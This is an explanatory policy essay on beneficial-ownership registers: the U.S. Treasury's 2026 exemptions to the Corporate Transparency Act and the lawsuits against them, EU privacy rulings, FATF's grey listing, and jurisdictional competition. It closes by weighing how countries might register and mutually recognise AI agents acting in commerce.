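$22.7 billion ÷ 32.6 million ≈ $696

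Most of the companies exempted from beneficial ownership reporting were small and law-abiding. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the exemption a victory for common sense.

The first year was by far the most expensive. FinCEN expected the cost to fall to $5.6 billion a year after that, and many companies had already filed when the exemption arrived. FinCEN also conceded that it could not do the analysis needed to value the lost information, and that its earlier estimates of that value were partly speculative. The Treasury therefore weighed an estimated cost against an unmeasured benefit, and a government that does this can drop a register that works.

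FinCEN kept the duty for foreign companies because it considers them riskier. It cites a FATF report in which most shell company cases involved a company in a foreign country. That finding is weaker support than it sounds, because which company counts as foreign depends on where the case starts. In a case about a corrupt official in Lagos, the foreign company could easily be from Delaware, where formation agents were especially lax when researchers posed as customers.

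FinCEN also relies on banks, which must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* calls this the primary source of domestic ownership information the police now have. But the requirement doesn't cover a company that owns a house and has no American bank account, and detectives have to find the right bank before they can ask about a company's owners. FinCEN has loosened this requirement too. According to Morrison Foerster, since February 2026 a bank may limit its checks to a customer's first account, unless it has reason to doubt what it was told or its own risk procedures require another check.

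| | Rules in 2024 | Rules since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | About 32.6 million | About 28,000 |
| Company formed in the US | Reports its owners, unless exempt | Reports nothing |
| Foreign company registered in a US state | Reports all its beneficial owners | Reports only owners who are not US persons |
| People who filed the company's papers | Reported for companies formed or registered from 2024 | Reported only for foreign companies, and only if not US persons |

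Only about 13,000 of those 28,000 foreign companies had filed by the end of 2025, although the penalties for not filing are the same as before.

The remaining duty is also easy to avoid. Suppose Greta Holm, who is not American, owns Kestrel, a Panamanian company registered to do business in Delaware. Kestrel has to report her. If Kestrel instead forms a Delaware subsidiary to do its American business, neither company has to report anyone. The states now suing the Treasury make this point, and add that a foreign company could simply transfer ownership to a US citizen.

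### The critics' answer and the plan to delete the data

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the exemptions on 27 October 2026. Oregon's attorney general, who leads the case, says the exemptions have made the Act nearly useless (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). The states argue that Congress did not authorise FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9 per cent of the companies the Act covered, and that FinCEN did not properly explain why it abandoned its earlier findings (The National Law Review, *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*).

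The Treasury can cite the Act, which lets it exempt "any entity or class of entities". But it also had to find that reports from American companies would not be highly useful, which is hard to reconcile with its 2022 risk assessment, where it called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness. *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (Weissinger and McClanahan, 2026) notes that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The states' case looks fairly strong, though no court has ruled on it.

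Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, filed their own suit in November. In response to the complaint that the rules burden millions to catch a few, they argue that the police can't know in advance which companies they will need to investigate, so the information is valuable only if the government collects it beforehand. This is true of any register, but on its own the argument would justify collecting almost anything. The prosecutors also need figures on how often investigators used the data and what they found.

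The deletion is more urgent than the exemption because nobody can reverse it. FinCEN intends to search the database once and remove everything about American companies and people. That search won't cover information filed after 10 February 2027, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The states say the CTA requires FinCEN to keep each company's records for at least five years after the company ends. It was unclear whether the deletion had begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

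At the end of November, the National Archives was still considering a schedule that would let FinCEN destroy the records. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction of Millions of Corporate* (2026) announced that 19 attorneys general from both parties had objected.

The Act itself remains law. In August, government lawyers told the Supreme Court that a future administration could rescind the exemptions, according to The National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told* reports that the National Small Business Association had asked the justices to strike down the Act for that reason. If an administration restores reporting after the deletion, companies that already filed may have to file again.

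The CTA had few defenders among the people it affected. Companies got nothing in return for filing reports, and the public could not search the database, so hardly anyone outside law enforcement noticed when the database stopped growing. An agent register might have more defenders, because a tyre dealer who checks an agent before each large sale would have a reason to complain if the register closed. The cyclist would benefit too, but people rarely lobby for a register before they have an accident and need it.

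### Privacy and the European registers

In Europe, registers lost some of their reach after legal challenges to public access. A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their ownership registers to anyone. Previously, applicants outside government and banking had to show a legitimate interest. In Luxembourg, a property company's beneficial owner, known in court as WM, asked the registry to hide his details because he feared that publishing them would expose him and his family to fraud, blackmail or kidnapping. A company called Sovim brought a similar case.

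In *WM and Sovim* (November 2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that fighting money laundering can justify a serious intrusion on privacy, but held that opening beneficial ownership registers to everyone went further than was strictly necessary. Anyone could use the data to build a picture of a person's wealth and investments, and once strangers had copied the data, the owner could do little to stop them misusing it. EU lawmakers had dropped the legitimate interest test partly because it was hard to define, but the court did not consider that a good enough reason.

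The judges also said that journalists and civil-society groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest. The decision therefore narrowed who could see the registers but, unlike the American exemption, left the duty to report in place. Even so, several countries closed their public registers within days, and journalists lost access while governments worked out a replacement.

That replacement takes effect in stages. Member states had until July 2026 to set up the new procedure for people with a legitimate interest, and the main regulation applies from July 2027. The rules provide for registers to recognise one another's decisions, so a journalist who has proved her interest to one country's register should not have to start from scratch in the next. Foreign companies will have to enter their owners in an EU register in certain cases, such as when they buy land or win a public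 contract there.

A register of agents would hold more sensitive data than a list of shareholders, since an agent's orders can reveal its user's illnesses or travel plans. Under the reasoning in *WM and Sovim*, an EU register that published every agent's principal would be vulnerable to legal challenge from the start. A register that revealed a name only after a court order would be much safer legally, but less convenient for a victim who can't afford a lawyer.

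### What FATF can do to a country that refuses

FATF can't fine a government that ignores its standard on ownership. Instead, it relies on publishing each country's grades, which are given by assessors drawn largely from other member countries. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on its grey list, which means they have agreed to fix the problems under FATF's supervision. The worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, go on its black list, and FATF asks other countries to take measures against them.

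The grey list puts pressure on governments through banks. A bank in London will ask more questions about a payment to a listed country, and it may decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. Governments work hard to get off the list for that reason. FATF also lists its own members, as it did with Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

International pressure of this kind seems to have had some effect. Tax Justice Network counted 34 jurisdictions with laws on registering beneficial owners in its 2018 index and 97 in the 2022 edition. It also stresses that the influence ran both ways, because some countries and the EU adopted registers before FATF asked for them. The laws vary widely in quality. Half of the companies in Luxembourg's register did not name anyone who owned or benefited from them, and often listed a senior manager instead.

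Pressure through banks works badly against a country whose banks and currency everyone else needs. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible grade on company ownership but did not put it on either list. FATF raised the grade in 2024, after the CTA took effect, but the Treasury has since removed most of the reporting that justified the higher grade. FATF could lower the grade again, but it decides by consensus among its members, and few banks anywhere could realistically treat every dollar payment as suspicious. Similarly, FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not then add it to a list.

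### Competition for company fees

LoPucki, who expects algorithms to use companies for crime, thinks governments have a financial reason not to ask questions about the companies they register. American states earn fees from companies that do business elsewhere, and a founder can choose the state with the most convenient law. Many legal scholars admire this competition. Roberta Romano called it the "genius of American corporate law", arguing that states compete to write rules that investors want.

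LoPucki replies that this theory covers only people inside the company, who chose to be there. Company law also determines who can control a company and what the police can learn about it, and those rules affect people outside it. He argues that if companies can choose their regulator and would prefer none, states will end up offering no meaningful regulation.

He checked eight places outside the United States to see how easily an algorithm could control a company there. The table lists the places from most to least welcoming and gives the most welcoming common company type in each, based on the law when he wrote in 2018.

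| Place | May two companies own each other? | Who receives the shareholders' names? | Human the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | Yes | Nobody | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah free zone (UAE) | Weak ban | The public | None |
| United Kingdom | No | The public | One director |
| China | Yes | The government | A director and a supervisor |
| Germany | Yes | The public | One director |
| Japan | Yes | The government | A representative |
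| India | Yes | The government | Two designated partners |
| Switzerland | No | The public | A managing director |

The first two places sell companies mainly to foreigners, as LoPucki's theory predicts, but so does Switzerland, which came last. None of the eight allowed a company without members, and LoPucki found them generally less receptive than American states. Formation agents in tax havens also handled the emails from invented consultants more carefully than agents in rich countries did. Selling companies to foreigners evidently doesn't force a government to drop every rule, especially when other governments are watching it.

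LoPucki also doubts that the humans required by law can do much. An Indian designated partner mostly files documents, and a British company could appoint two other companies as directors to outvote its one human director. The law seemed to give the human real power over management or supervision only in Switzerland and China.

Germany provides better support for his theory. Its ordinary private company needed €25,000 of capital, while a British one could start with £1. After rulings by the EU's top court made member states recognise one another's companies, Germans began forming British companies to run German businesses. LoPucki cites research that found these British companies soon made up more than a tenth of new limited companies in Germany. In 2008 Germany introduced a version of its private company that could start with €1 but had to save a quarter of each year's profit until it reached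 the old minimum. Foreign competition had removed most of the capital rule's protection for anyone injured in the company's first year, although the rule itself remained.

### Delaware, Argentina and the threat of going offshore

Delaware is the obvious place to test LoPucki's theory on AI, because the state depends heavily on company fees. Its proposed trial of companies run by AI agents would require applicants to satisfy a committee and meet capital requirements, and the programme would expire, so it does not look like a race to deregulate. The harder test would come if the trial succeeded and a rival state offered the same kind of company without a committee, because Delaware would then have to decide how many customers it was willing to lose to keep its safeguards.

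Argentina's bill, which requires much less of an automated company, fits the theory better. But it is still in committee, so it is too early to tell whether founders would choose Argentina or whether other governments would copy the bill.

Supporters of such plans can reply that refusing to let agents have companies at home would only drive them offshore. The home country would then have no register to search, no capital rule to enforce and perhaps no defendant its courts could reach. The argument has some force, because Bayern's method for putting software in control of a company needs only one willing American state, and an agent can fill in a foreign form as easily as a domestic one.

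The reply is much weaker once an agent needs customers. Holm's agent could move its company to another country in an afternoon, but the parcels, the vans and the people it might injure would still be in Britain, and Britain would still control the banks and insurers that serve them. A small state might relax its rules for fear of losing company fees, but a country with a large market can set conditions for any company doing business there, wherever it is registered.

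Some governments already do this for property. Since 2022 Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register their beneficial owners, and a company that doesn't comply will have trouble selling the land. Britain could adopt the rule without help from the countries where those companies are incorporated, such as Panama.

### Recognising foreign agents

Suppose an agent registered in another country orders £9,000 of tyres from a British dealer. The dealer's software can verify a foreign signature as easily as a British one, but the dealer also needs to know whether the foreign registry checked anything before issuing the credential.

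The simplest solution for trade is mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the other's registrations. Without minimum standards, owners would register their agents in whichever recognised country required the least, and every other country would have to admit them. This would repeat what happened to Germany's capital rule, but faster.

A recognised registry would at least have to trace each agent to a human whose identity someone has checked, since the dealer's own government can't easily check a passport abroad. It should also have to answer a foreign court's request within days and cancel credentials quickly, because an agent can place many orders in the time two justice ministries take to exchange letters. For agents that could injure strangers, the countries would need to agree on insurance that pays in the victim's country. Insurance would probably be the hardest part to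 negotiate, because it costs money and the countries with the cheapest registers would lose business.

Somebody must also be able to stop recognizing a registry that no longer does its job. FATF's process takes years and depends on consensus, but browser makers have acted faster. In 2011 they stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates to websites, after an intruder used its systems to produce false ones. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. Banks and large platforms could likewise stop accepting credentials from a careless agent registry without waiting for a treaty. That would give a few companies a lot of power, so a foreign registry would need some way to appeal.

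A country could refuse service to agents from anywhere it doesn't recognise. Hadfield's proposed duty on businesses to check registration would help enforce this, because a British court can fine a British business even if it can't reach the agent's owner. Honest foreign users would need another way to get access, such as registering directly with the British registry and naming someone in Britain who can receive legal papers.

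The same duty would have to apply to domestic agents. Otherwise the foreign owner could form a British company, make it the agent's principal and avoid the check, just as Kestrel could avoid reporting by forming a Delaware subsidiary. Equal treatment would also make it harder for a government to use safety checks as an excuse to protect its own AI companies.

Refusing service wouldn't stop a foreign agent from breaking into a network, so the countries would still need to help each other trace attacks through cloud providers and payment records.

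The size of the country that stays out also matters. Britain could refuse agents from a small island that sold registrations without asking questions, and few British customers would notice. If the United States had no register, refusing every American agent would cut British businesses off from many of the services they use, and the government would face pressure to make an exception. A group of countries with a large combined market, such as the EU, could keep refusing American agents for longer, since American AI companies would lose more by giving up that market than by registering their agents.
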